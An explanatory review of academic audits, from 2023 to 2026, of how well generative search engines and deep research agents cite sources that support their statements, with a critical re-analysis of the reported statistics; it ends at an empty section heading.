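# Academic audits of citation accuracy in generative search engines since 2023

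## How the 2023 Stanford audit measured citations and what it found

A generative search engine retrieves web pages and writes an answer to a query, citing those pages in the text. A conventional search engine returns a list of links to pages for the user to read. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an explainer from the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes the newer kind as a cross between a search engine and a chatbot. The system first runs an ordinary search, then feeds text from the top results to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text). The model writes an answer with numbered markers that link to the pages.

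The model should draw on the retrieved pages, but nothing guarantees that it will. One sentence in an answer may closely paraphrase a page while the next comes from the model's training, and the two look alike. A cited page may also not support the sentence that cites it. Since 2023, academic researchers have audited these systems by comparing their answers with the pages they cite.

Laboratories had trained experimental systems to cite evidence, including OpenAI's WebGPT in 2021 and Google's LaMDA in 2022. By early 2023 companies were offering such systems to the public, and Microsoft counted 45 million chats in the first month of its Bing Chat preview. Three Stanford computer scientists, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), tested Bing Chat and three competitors in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They released a preprint in April 2023 and published the final version that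 December in the findings volume of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

### Verifiability and truth

The audit measured verifiability, a term that Liu and colleagues took from Wikipedia, where editors must provide sources that fully support what they write. An answer is verifiable if readers can confirm every statement in it from the pages cited for that statement. A verifiable statement can still be false. The instructions to raters listed "The moon landing was staged" among the sentences that need a citation, and a conspiracy theorist's web page would fully support it. "The sky is blue" is true but unverifiable if it has no citation. The researchers chose verifiability because truth is difficult to judge for all but the simplest claims, whereas a reader with a good citation can open the page and decide how far to trust it. They acknowledged that users may not check citations,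 and left factual accuracy to other studies.

The paper illustrates citation errors with a three-sentence answer to a query about the James Webb Space Telescope's latest discoveries. The first sentence, on the telescope's purpose, has no citation. The second says that Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet orbiting another star) and captured the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form. It cites a NASA page about researchers who used Webb to confirm that an exoplanet exists, which is a different achievement. It also cites a CNN page that covers the Pillars and so supports part of the sentence. Only the third sentence, on Webb's planned study of an object from interstellar space, has a citation that fully supports it.

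### Four products and 1,450 queries

Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither included citations at the time. The scores are now dated. Microsoft (2023) renamed Bing Chat "Microsoft Copilot" in November 2023. The data company Snowflake (2023) had announced in May that it was buying Neeva, whose search engine was to close on June 2, according to TechRadar's *Private search engine Neeva to give up its dream of replacing Google*. YouChat's maker, You.com, now advertises *Search and inference for AI* to developers. Perplexity was still planning a 2028 stock-market listing in June 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *Perplexity keeps 2028 IPO plan as OpenAI and Anthropic file*.

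Each product received the same 1,450 queries, drawn from 12 pools, which the paper calls distributions. Five pools supplied 150 queries each:

- essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"
- debate questions that an OpenAI language model had generated
- older questions from "Explain Like I'm Five," a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations in lay terms
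- new questions from the same forum
- keyword searches based on the titles of wikiHow articles, such as "cut avocado"

The other 700 queries came from NaturalQuestions, a public dataset of real Google queries with answers located in Wikipedia. The audit divided them into seven groups of 100, based on whether Wikipedia had an answer, whether that answer was a paragraph, a list or a table, and whether a short phrase within it answered the question.

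The researchers used new Reddit questions because a product could do well on an old one by finding the original thread and copying the replies. In their April 2023 preprint, Liu, Zhang and Liang report that they watched the forum and sent each new question to the products within five minutes of its posting, before search engines could have indexed the thread. They also ran every query in a separate browser session, so that earlier searches could not shape the answer, and kept Bing Chat on its default "Balanced" setting.

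The team collected the answers between late February and late March 2023 and kept only the first complete response to each query. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries, which it could do because its answers appeared within an ordinary page of search results. The other three systems were built for conversation and answered more than 99.5% of queries. This left a little under 5,500 answers to rate.

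### What the raters did

People made all the judgments in this audit; language models were first used as judges in later ones. Liu and colleagues recruited 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In a qualifying round, candidates read the guidelines, rated five sample answers and received individual feedback. Workers took about four minutes on average to rate an answer with citations and were paid one dollar for each.

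In the first of three steps, raters read each answer with its citations removed and scored, from 1 to 5, its fluency and its perceived utility, meaning how much they agreed that it was helpful and informative. Fluency averaged 4.48 and perceived utility 4.50, but the products with higher utility scores had less precise citations.

In the second step, raters set aside the few sentences that needed no source, such as questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself. Every statement about the outside world needed a citation, even "The Pope is Catholic," because the researchers reasoned that what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The rule is defensible but strict. A product that leaves obvious facts uncited, as an ordinary writer would, loses points.

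In the third step, raters opened the cited pages and judged whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation" followed by the statement. They recorded full support, partial support or no support for each citation. Where a sentence had several citations, they also judged whether the pages together supported all of it. According to the notes to the data that Liu, Zhang and Liang released, a citation counted as no support if a paywall or dead link kept the rater from opening the page, if the page both supported and refuted the sentence, or if the sentence was too garbled to judge. Some of the failures therefore reflect problems with access or clarity, although a reader can't verify a sentence with a page that won't open either.

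One person rated each answer. To check how much the results depended on the rater, the team had three people rate each of 250 randomly chosen answers. Pairs of raters agreed 94.6% of the time on whether a sentence needed a source. They agreed about 82% of the time on the harder questions of whether a citation supports its sentence and whether several citations together do so. Liu and colleagues call this high agreement, and it is good enough for averages over thousands of sentences. But because trained raters disagreed on nearly one in five of these harder judgments, a gap of a point or so between two products is weak evidence of a real difference.

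### Recall, precision and the rule for partial support

The researchers calculated two scores from these judgments. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support, and a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer could score well on recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, but precision would penalize the useless citations.

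Partial support needs a rule of its own. Suppose a sentence names two health benefits of cycling, better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, yet the pair does, and it would be perverse to mark both citations as errors. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit to a partially supporting citation if two conditions hold: the sentence's citations together support all of it, and no single one of them does so alone. In symbols,

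precision = (F + P) / N

where F is the number of fully supporting citations, P the number of partially supporting ones that meet both conditions, and N the number of all citations in the answer. A third figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a product with very poor recall scores low even if its precision is good.

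The paper gives a schematic answer of three sentences as an example. The first sentence has two citations, which each support part of it and together support all of it. The second has one citation, to a page that does not support it. The third has none. One sentence in three has full support, so recall is 1/3. Two of the three citations, the partial ones, count toward precision, so precision is 2/3. F1 is then 2 × (2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 + 1/3), or 4/9, about 0.44. If one of the first sentence's two pages had supported all of it, the other citation would no longer count and precision would fall to 1/3, although the reader would be no worse off. The measure thus favors answers that leave out redundant citations. Another of the paper's examples has perfect recall but a precision of only 37.5%, because only three of its eight citations count.

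### The scores

| Product | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | F1 (%) | Queries with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 | under 0.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 22.7% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | under 0.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 | under 0.5% |
| Mean of the four | 51.5 | 74.5 | 57.6 | |

The audit's best-known result is the mean recall of 51.5% in the bottom row, the source of the statement that only about half of the sentences in these answers had full support. It is an unweighted mean of four scores (58.7%, 67.6%, 68.7% and 11.1%), so every product counts equally, however many people used it. Without YouChat, which scored 11.1%, mean recall is 65.0%, and about a third of sentences lack full support instead of half. Precision changes less, from 74.5% to 78.1%.

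The average describes neither YouChat nor Bing Chat well. Nearly two-thirds of YouChat's citations supported their sentences, but only one sentence in nine had full support, which suggests that most of its sentences had no citation at all. In an example from the preprint by Liu and colleagues, YouChat answered an essay question on cooperation and competition in four sentences and cited no sources. By contrast, nine in ten of Bing Chat's citations supported their sentences, though about 41% of its sentences lacked full support.

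NeevaAI's scores cover only the roughly 1,120 queries it answered. Liu and colleagues found that it scored slightly below perplexity.ai on both measures, even though a product that skips queries can avoid the hard ones. They warn against comparing the two products directly because each answered a slightly different set of questions.

Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a single claim and sentences are easy to count consistently. A sentence that makes four claims and has support for only three therefore fails, just as an invented one does. Stanford HAI's summary that about half of the statements "have no supportive citations" is too strong, because the failures include partly supported sentences. The researchers also credited a citation only to the sentence that contains it, so if a product put one citation after two sentences to cover both,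 the first would count as uncited.

In the data that Liu and colleagues released, 8,042 of the 11,037 judgments of single citations (73%) are full support, 1,900 (17%) are partial support and 1,095 (10%) are no support. These counts pool the four products, so products that cite heavily carry more weight here than in the table. Most citations that fell short linked to a page that supported part of the sentence. Readers may find this error harder to catch than a complete lack of support, because a quick look at the page turns up something relevant.

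### How the type of query changed the results

Recall depended heavily on the question. Averaged over the four products, it ranged from 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions to 65.9% on Google queries that a Wikipedia paragraph answers with a short phrase. It was 47.9% on debate questions and 52.5% on the wikiHow searches. YouChat lowers all of these averages, but the other three products together show the same pattern, averaging 58.0% on the essay questions and 77.3% on those Google queries. Precision varied less, from 67.8% to 81.5%, with the same two question sets at the extremes.

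Liu and colleagues suspect that retrieval explains the difference. The model can copy or paraphrase a page that answers the question and cite it, but when no such page exists, it still writes an answer, without support. In their preprint's example, a conventional search for "Could the EU learn anything from the Roman Empire?" returned no page that directly answered the question. A useful reply would have to combine material from several pages and reason about the parallels. Some factual questions pose the same difficulty. Recall was only 47.1% on queries whose answer is in a Wikipedia table but not in any single cell, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child. The explanation fits the figures, but the researchers did not test it by changing what the products retrieved.

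The 51.5% average recall therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the four products tested. Recall averaged 47.8% on the five pools outside NaturalQuestions, which supplied just over half of the 1,450 queries, and 58.5% on the Google queries that a Wikipedia passage answers. The researchers chose the pools for breadth and did not weight them by how often people ask each kind of question.

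The precaution of using live Reddit questions made little difference. Recall was 48.5% on the old questions and 46.0% on the new ones, and precision was 73.2% and 71.3%. The products sometimes found the old threads, citing a page from the forum in 17.6% of their answers to old questions and less than 1% of their answers to new ones. But those pages made up only 6.0% of the citations in the old-question answers. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues suggest that the products tended to cite several pages even when one of them already contained the answer.

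## How the findings were received and whether useful answers are less well supported

From their ratings, Liu, Zhang and Liang reported a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They wrote that "the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations," and Liu told Stanford HAI that the statements that look most convincing are "the ones we should be most suspicious of." If this held for individual answers, readers would have most reason to doubt the answers they liked best, but the evidence for it is much weaker than such a high correlation suggests.

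### A correlation between four averages

The −0.96 describes four pairs of numbers, one pair for each product.

| Product | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 |

Precision falls as utility rises, except that perplexity.ai scores slightly higher than NeevaAI on both. But four data points leave a lot of room for chance. A correlation among so few must exceed 0.95 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test, and this one barely does. The utility scores also span only 0.28 of a point.

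The pattern is weaker for citation recall, which is arguably the better measure of how well an answer is supported because it also penalizes sentences with no citation. Recall correlates with utility at about −0.53, but that figure is negative only because of YouChat. Without YouChat, the correlation is about +0.96, which means that the more useful of the other three products also had more fully supported sentences. The correlation between precision and utility stays negative without YouChat, at about −0.92. Both correlations without YouChat rest on three data points, which are even weaker evidence than four.

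A larger problem is that a pattern between products may not hold within any of them. Suppose one product's answers have stiff prose and careful citations, while another's have engaging prose and careless citations. Their averages would line up as in the table even if each product's most useful answers were also its best supported. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a pattern between groups also holds among their members.

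The audit's results give some reason to think that, within a product, more useful answers are better supported. Liu and colleagues list utility and precision separately for each of their 12 query types. Across those types, the two scores are positively correlated in every product, at 0.25 for Bing Chat, 0.37 for NeevaAI, 0.68 for YouChat and 0.77 for perplexity.ai. A likely reason is that questions with clear answers on the web are easier both to answer well and to cite well. But each score is an average over 100 or 150 queries, so the correlations may not hold for individual answers. The ratings that Liu and colleagues released could be used to test this.

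### Copying as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suspected that copying explained why answers that seemed more useful tended to be less well supported. If a product copies or closely paraphrases a page, the resulting sentence will almost always be supported by that page but may not answer the question. A product that strays from its sources has more freedom to write something that reads well and seems relevant, but its sources are less likely to support it.

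To test this, the researchers used the evidence that raters had recorded. Whenever raters found that a citation gave full or partial support, they pasted in the shortest passage from the page that justified their judgment. The researchers then compared each generated sentence with its passage on two standard measures of text similarity. BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their words in context. Bing Chat had the highest BLEU score, 44.1, against 22.3 to 30.0 for the others. Both measures correlated with citation precision at 0.80.

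This correlation is also based on only four points, and it depends on Bing Chat. Among the other three products, the correlation is negative, at about −0.4 for both measures, because perplexity.ai copied least and still had the second-highest precision. The figures are consistent with copying explaining Bing Chat's results in early 2023, but they don't establish a general rule about generative search engines.

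The paper's example also comes from Bing Chat, which was given an All Souls essay question on whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Conventional search results for that query were about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from such pages. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was largely irrelevant. Across all the essay questions, Bing Chat had higher precision than YouChat (88.8% versus 51.1%) but lower utility (4.15 versus 4.53). In the Stanford HAI article, Liu used the term "Franken-response" for the clumsier results, which were stitched together from different pages and were well supported but unconvincing.

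### A direct test of the trade-off

Comparing commercial products can't isolate the effect of copying, because they also differ in their language models, search results and design. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), also at Stanford, removed most of those differences in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They gave the language model GPT-4 the same source material for each query and varied how far the answer could depart from it. This produced five kinds of response:

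- a list of excerpts from the sources, much like a page of search results
- an answer built from word-for-word quotations
- a paraphrase of those quotations that added and removed nothing
- an "entailed" answer, which could condense the quotations and draw conclusions from them but not add claims
- an "abstractive" answer, which could add information that the quotations did not contain

They also tested two systems that could find citations after writing the answer. One combined GPT-4 with a Google citation tool, and the other was Google's Gemini chatbot with its "double-check" feature, which the researchers sampled in August and September 2024. The 480 queries included ordinary Google searches, requests for explanations that a third-grader could follow, questions that required combining facts from several sources, and medical questions. Thirty-one Mechanical Turk workers rated the responses.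 The paper's "citation coverage," the share of sentences whose citations support every claim in them, is similar to the 2023 audit's citation recall.

Perceived utility rose as answers moved further from their sources, by as much as 200% from the list of excerpts to the freest answers. That percentage is hard to interpret because the study used a scale of 1 to 3, on which an average can rise by 200% only by going from the lowest possible score to the highest. The comparison also started from a low baseline, a list of excerpts that averaged 236 words and left readers to find the answer themselves.

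Support fell at the same time, but unevenly. Based on the paper's counts of failures, about 90% of sentences in the quoted answers had full support, compared with 89% in the paraphrased answers, 85% in the entailed answers and 76% in the abstractive ones. Coverage was 43.4% for GPT-4 with the citation tool and 15.0% for Gemini. Raters found the entailed answers about as useful as Gemini's, but the entailed answers had more than five times the share of fully supported sentences. GPT-4 rewrote quoted answers in the entailed form, and 90% of those that had missed the top utility rating then received it.

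Worledge and colleagues thus found that more useful answers were less well supported, but much of the gain in usefulness came with a loss of only about five points of coverage. There was almost no trade-off in citation precision. All the versions in which GPT-4 chose its quotations before writing scored between 95% and 100%. Those scores are not comparable with the 2023 figure of 74.5%, because here a citation counted as precise if it supported at least one claim in the sentence. The two systems that found citations after writing scored lower even by this easier standard, often because they cited pages that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it.

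The largest drops in coverage also need careful interpretation. The abstractive answers had less support by design, because the researchers told GPT-4 to add information. Gemini's double-check feature attached at most one citation to a sentence, and 84% of its failures were sentences with no citation, which readers can see at a glance. Partial support takes longer to detect, and it accounted for two-thirds of the failures in the entailed answers. Raters also took more than 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for some of the freest answers.

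### How others reported and used the audit

The audit's findings became simpler and stronger as other people repeated them. Stanford HAI's article of May 2023 used the phrase "no supportive citations," and its subheading went further, stating that "50% of generative search engine responses lack supportive citations." The audit's figure was for sentences, and an answer with one unsupported sentence in four still has support for the rest. The subheading also called a quarter of the citations "off point," although under the audit's rules a citation could fall short while supporting part of its sentence.

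Liu said in the article that the products were not "ready for prime time" and that a source for every statement was "the bare minimum" he needed before he could start to trust them. But he expected technical fixes to work. He suggested, as a first step, that products show ordinary search results below the generated answer, as NeevaAI already did.

Li and Aral (2025) cite the audit in *Human Trust in AI Search* as a source for the statement that generative search often produces incorrect information, but the audit did not test whether the information was correct. Worledge and colleagues described the result more exactly, as the share of sentences needing citations that had correct ones. They also adapted the audit's measures for their own experiment.

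The audit kept only one answer per query, which is a weakness because the same query can produce different results on different runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) focuses on this variation and cites earlier work that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google showed an AI Overview at all for repeated queries. Such random variation should largely average out over 1,450 queries, so it has little effect on the headline scores. It matters more for individual examples, since a second run of the James Webb query might have produced better or worse citations.

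### Whether readers notice bad citations

The audit's raters scored utility before they saw any citations, so their scores don't measure how citations affect a reader's trust. Liu suspected that few people check citations and told Stanford HAI that when he reads Wikipedia, "I almost never check the sources it cites." Later studies have tested how readers respond to citations, including bad ones.

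Li and Aral ran the largest of these experiments in spring 2024, with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read nine answers from Google's generative search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen group of 785 saw clickable references, and a comparison group of 814 saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12, which are statistically significant but small effects.

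To test whether bad references affected trust, the researchers replaced one link in some of the answers. They used a broken link for five questions and an irrelevant page for two others. They left out the remaining two because Google's original answers already misused their sources. For instance, the answer about government policies to fight inflation cited an article on fighting deflation. Replacing a link lowered trust by only 0.02, a difference that chance could easily explain. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or invented.

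That conclusion is firmer for broken links than for irrelevant ones. The estimated effect of an irrelevant link was close to zero, but its margin of error was about 0.13 in either direction, larger than the 0.09 that references had added. The experiment therefore can't rule out that an irrelevant link cancels the benefit of having references. Irrelevant links matter more for citation audits, which mostly deal with pages that open but don't support the text. Each altered answer also had only one bad link, so the result doesn't show how people react when all the citations are wrong.

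Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested that more extreme case in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants asked their own questions and received ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

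Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 of a point compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones, which removed about two-thirds of the gain. According to the abstract, trust increased "even when the citations were random," but the remaining 0.13 is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.09 on the two estimates. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated some 3,000 ratings as independent although each participant supplied about ten. The experiment is better evidence that people penalize unrelated citations than that such citations increase their trust.

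Participants rarely checked the citations, however. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, though 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. People who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have revealed problems, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

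The evidence from everyday use comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), who built *Search Arena*, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous search-based chatbots and voted for the better answer. They collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, and so did answers with more irrelevant ones (estimated coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

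Miroyan and colleagues infer that users may respond to the mere presence of citations. They stress that their analysis is correlational. Length is one possible confounder, because longer answers also won more votes and have room for more citations of every kind. The result also bears on the 2023 claim. In comparisons between individual answers, voters didn't mark down irrelevant citations, but they tended to prefer the answer with more supporting ones, which would be surprising if the best-liked answers were generally the worst supported.

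A smaller study suggests why users can miss such citations. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Participants trusted the answers more because of the citations and felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot.

Other experiments have found that citations can make people more discerning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large preregistered experiment in which source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyzes data. Citations made its correct claims seem more accurate to participants and its incorrect claims seem less accurate. Those citations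 opened a small window showing the steps and results behind the claim, whereas a generative search engine usually links to a whole web page, where the reader has to find the relevant passage. This ease of checking may explain part of the difference in results.

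## Follow-up audits of answer engines and deep research agents, 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 Stanford audit, a rater needed about four minutes to check one answer. Companies have since introduced deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. For a report with 140 statements and 18 sources, checking every statement against every source would take about 2,500 comparisons. Most later audits have therefore used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a page supports a statement.

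The later audits also measure different things. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The 2023 audit dealt mainly with the second question. Later ones cover all three, and one tested whether systems could identify the original source of a news story. The audits' error rates can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other.

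### Experts as auditors

Two early studies used experts instead of crowd workers. In one, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) had ten domain experts assess the accuracy and sourcing of two language models' answers to 100 expert-written questions.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one of three answer engines: Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat. Participants asked questions from their own fields and questions on debated topics, and the researchers sorted their complaints into 16 types of failure. All 21 participants complained of citations that misrepresented the cited page or did not support the statement. One thought a statement was true but could not find it in the cited source. Eighteen participants complained of claims with no citation. Participants hovered over about two sources per question with the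 answer engines and about 12 with Google.

### DeepTRACE and its two matrices

The researchers turned these failures into eight measures that software could calculate. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the measures to nine systems. Four were search modes, from OpenAI, You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat, and five were deep research modes, from the same four providers and Google. Each system received 303 questions from the usability study, of which 168 were slanted debate questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 were technical questions from the participants' fields.

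A language model first splits each answer into statements and marks the relevant ones, leaving out remarks such as "That's a great question!" Software then downloads the text of every source the system listed. The researchers excluded the pages that would not open, about 15% of the total, whereas the 2023 audit counted citations to such pages as failures.

The results go into two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix shows which sources each statement cites. The factual support matrix shows which sources an LLM judge found to support each statement, whether or not the system cited them. The 2023 raters looked only at cited pages, so they could not tell when a system had listed a supporting source but cited a different one.

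Two of the measures compare the grids:

citation accuracy = accurate citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = accurate citations / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

The paper's example is an answer with seven statements, six of them relevant, and five sources. Four of its seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix shows ten cases where a source supports a statement, and the answer correctly cites four of them, so citation thoroughness is 4/10. Two of the three inaccurate citations belong to the third statement, which none of the five sources supports. The other belongs to the sixth statement, which a different listed source supports. A third measure, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, is 1/6.

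Citation accuracy is close to the 2023 audit's citation precision, but thoroughness differs from citation recall. If five listed sources support a statement and the answer cites one of them, the reader has all the evidence needed, yet thoroughness is only 20%. The share of unsupported statements is closer to the reverse of recall, but it is more lenient because a statement with no citation counts as supported if any listed source backs it up.

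### What DeepTRACE found

Venkit and colleagues report that 40% to 68% of citations were accurate in the search modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat. Between 23% and 47% of relevant statements in the You.com and Perplexity answers had no support. The table shows the results for the five deep research modes, with GPT-5's search mode for comparison.

| System | Statements per answer | Citations per statement | Relevant statements (%) | Relevant statements unsupported (%) | Citation accuracy (%) | Citation thoroughness (%) |
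|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 1.4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 0.3 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 search | 34.9 | 0.4 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

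GPT-5's deep research mode scored best on every measure of support, far ahead of its search mode. The other deep research agents left more than half of their relevant statements unsupported. Despite its better citations, GPT-5 deep research gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the debate questions, the lowest rate in the table.

### Problems with the DeepTRACE figures

Several of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged 30.1 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations each. If 58.0% of those are accurate, a typical report has three or four accurate citations, which should support three or four statements unless several are attached to the same sentence. But a report has only about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those are unsupported, only about one report in six contains a supported one.

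Both figures could be right if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements, but that is unlikely because the researchers told the model that sentences with a citation are "almost always core statements." Copilot's results have the same problem, with about seven accurate citations per report but only one supported relevant statement in every two reports. The researchers may have averaged the two measures over different sets of reports, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

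There are other signs of error. For GPT-5, the share of relevant statements and the share of those that are unsupported add up to exactly 100% in both modes (87.5 and 12.5, 41.1 and 58.9), although the definitions don't require this. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The researchers call the score "problematic," a label they reserve for scores below 50%, so they may have meant the lower number.

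The evidence for the judge's reliability is also thin. Human annotators checked 100 of its decisions, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's. If the judge and the annotators each accepted half of the statements, they would have agreed on 81%, about as often as pairs of human raters did in 2023. But with only 100 items, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. The correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, and either bias would distort the averages.

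The correlation of 0.62 may not describe the judge that produced the results. In DeepTRACE, Venkit and colleagues name GPT-5 as the judge in the main text and GPT-4 in an appendix. Their 2024 study reported the same correlation, also on 100 items, for a third model, GPT-4o. Both papers put the number of support checks at about 80,000. That is plausible for the three search engines in the earlier study, but the averages in DeepTRACE's table imply roughly 785,000 checks for GPT-5 deep research alone. Some of DeepTRACE's search-mode figures, including Perplexity's average of 18.8 statements per answer, exactly match those in the 2024 paper, so they may be a year older than August 27, 2025, the date DeepTRACE gives for its results.

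The judge could answer "full," "partial" or "none," but the support matrix allows only yes or no. The researchers do not say how they converted partial support to yes or no. In the 2023 audit, 17% of judgments of single citations were partial support, so the conversion method could change the accuracy scores considerably.

GPT-5 deep research had the smallest share of unsupported statements, by a wide enough margin that it probably does rank first. The percentages, especially Perplexity's 97.5%, are not reliable enough to quote as error rates.

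### Medical answers and physician checks

A medical audit has stronger evidence that its automated judge is reliable. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues used a system they built, SourceCheckup, to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven language models' answers to 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

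One of the two figures for GPT-4o measures individual statements, and the other measures whole responses. A response is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If the 30% of statements that lacked support were spread at random, only about a third of three-statement responses would be fully supported (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and fewer of the longer ones. More than half of the responses were fully supported, which suggests that unsupported statements are concentrated in certain responses.

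Four of the researchers described an earlier version, with five models and 1,200 questions, in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). Physicians reviewed hundreds of pairs, and the GPT-4 judge agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to agree with than a single doctor because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

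In a serious case from the same article, an answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but its source discussed only biphasic devices, which send it in both. Results were worst on questions from a Reddit forum where laypeople ask doctors for advice, so the patients who most need reliable sources may be the least likely to get them. GPT-4 with web retrieval gave fully supported answers to only 30% of those questions.

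The choice of judge can greatly affect an audit's results. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) used three LLM judges to check 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had attributed to YouTube videos. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge.

A supporting source is also less useful if it is unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) presents a method for checking both whether sources are credible and whether they support the answers. The researchers split answers into atomic claims, or single facts, and recorded whether the source supporting each one was credible.

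### Links to pages that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed to open, they checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed the address as invented if the archive had no copy from any date, and as real but since removed if it had one.

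Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses failed to open, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues call the second range a conservative lower bound, but those figures could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

The researchers also report that deep research agents invent more addresses than ordinary language models with search, at 10.7% versus 4.8%. This difference comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which had the highest rate, 13.3%, and supplied nearly three-quarters of the addresses in the deep research group. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rates of six of the eight search models.

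Broken web addresses are also the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works and let them correct their own citations. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because the site blocked automated visits, but most of those sampled were live or merely blocked.

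### Whether the link leads to the right article

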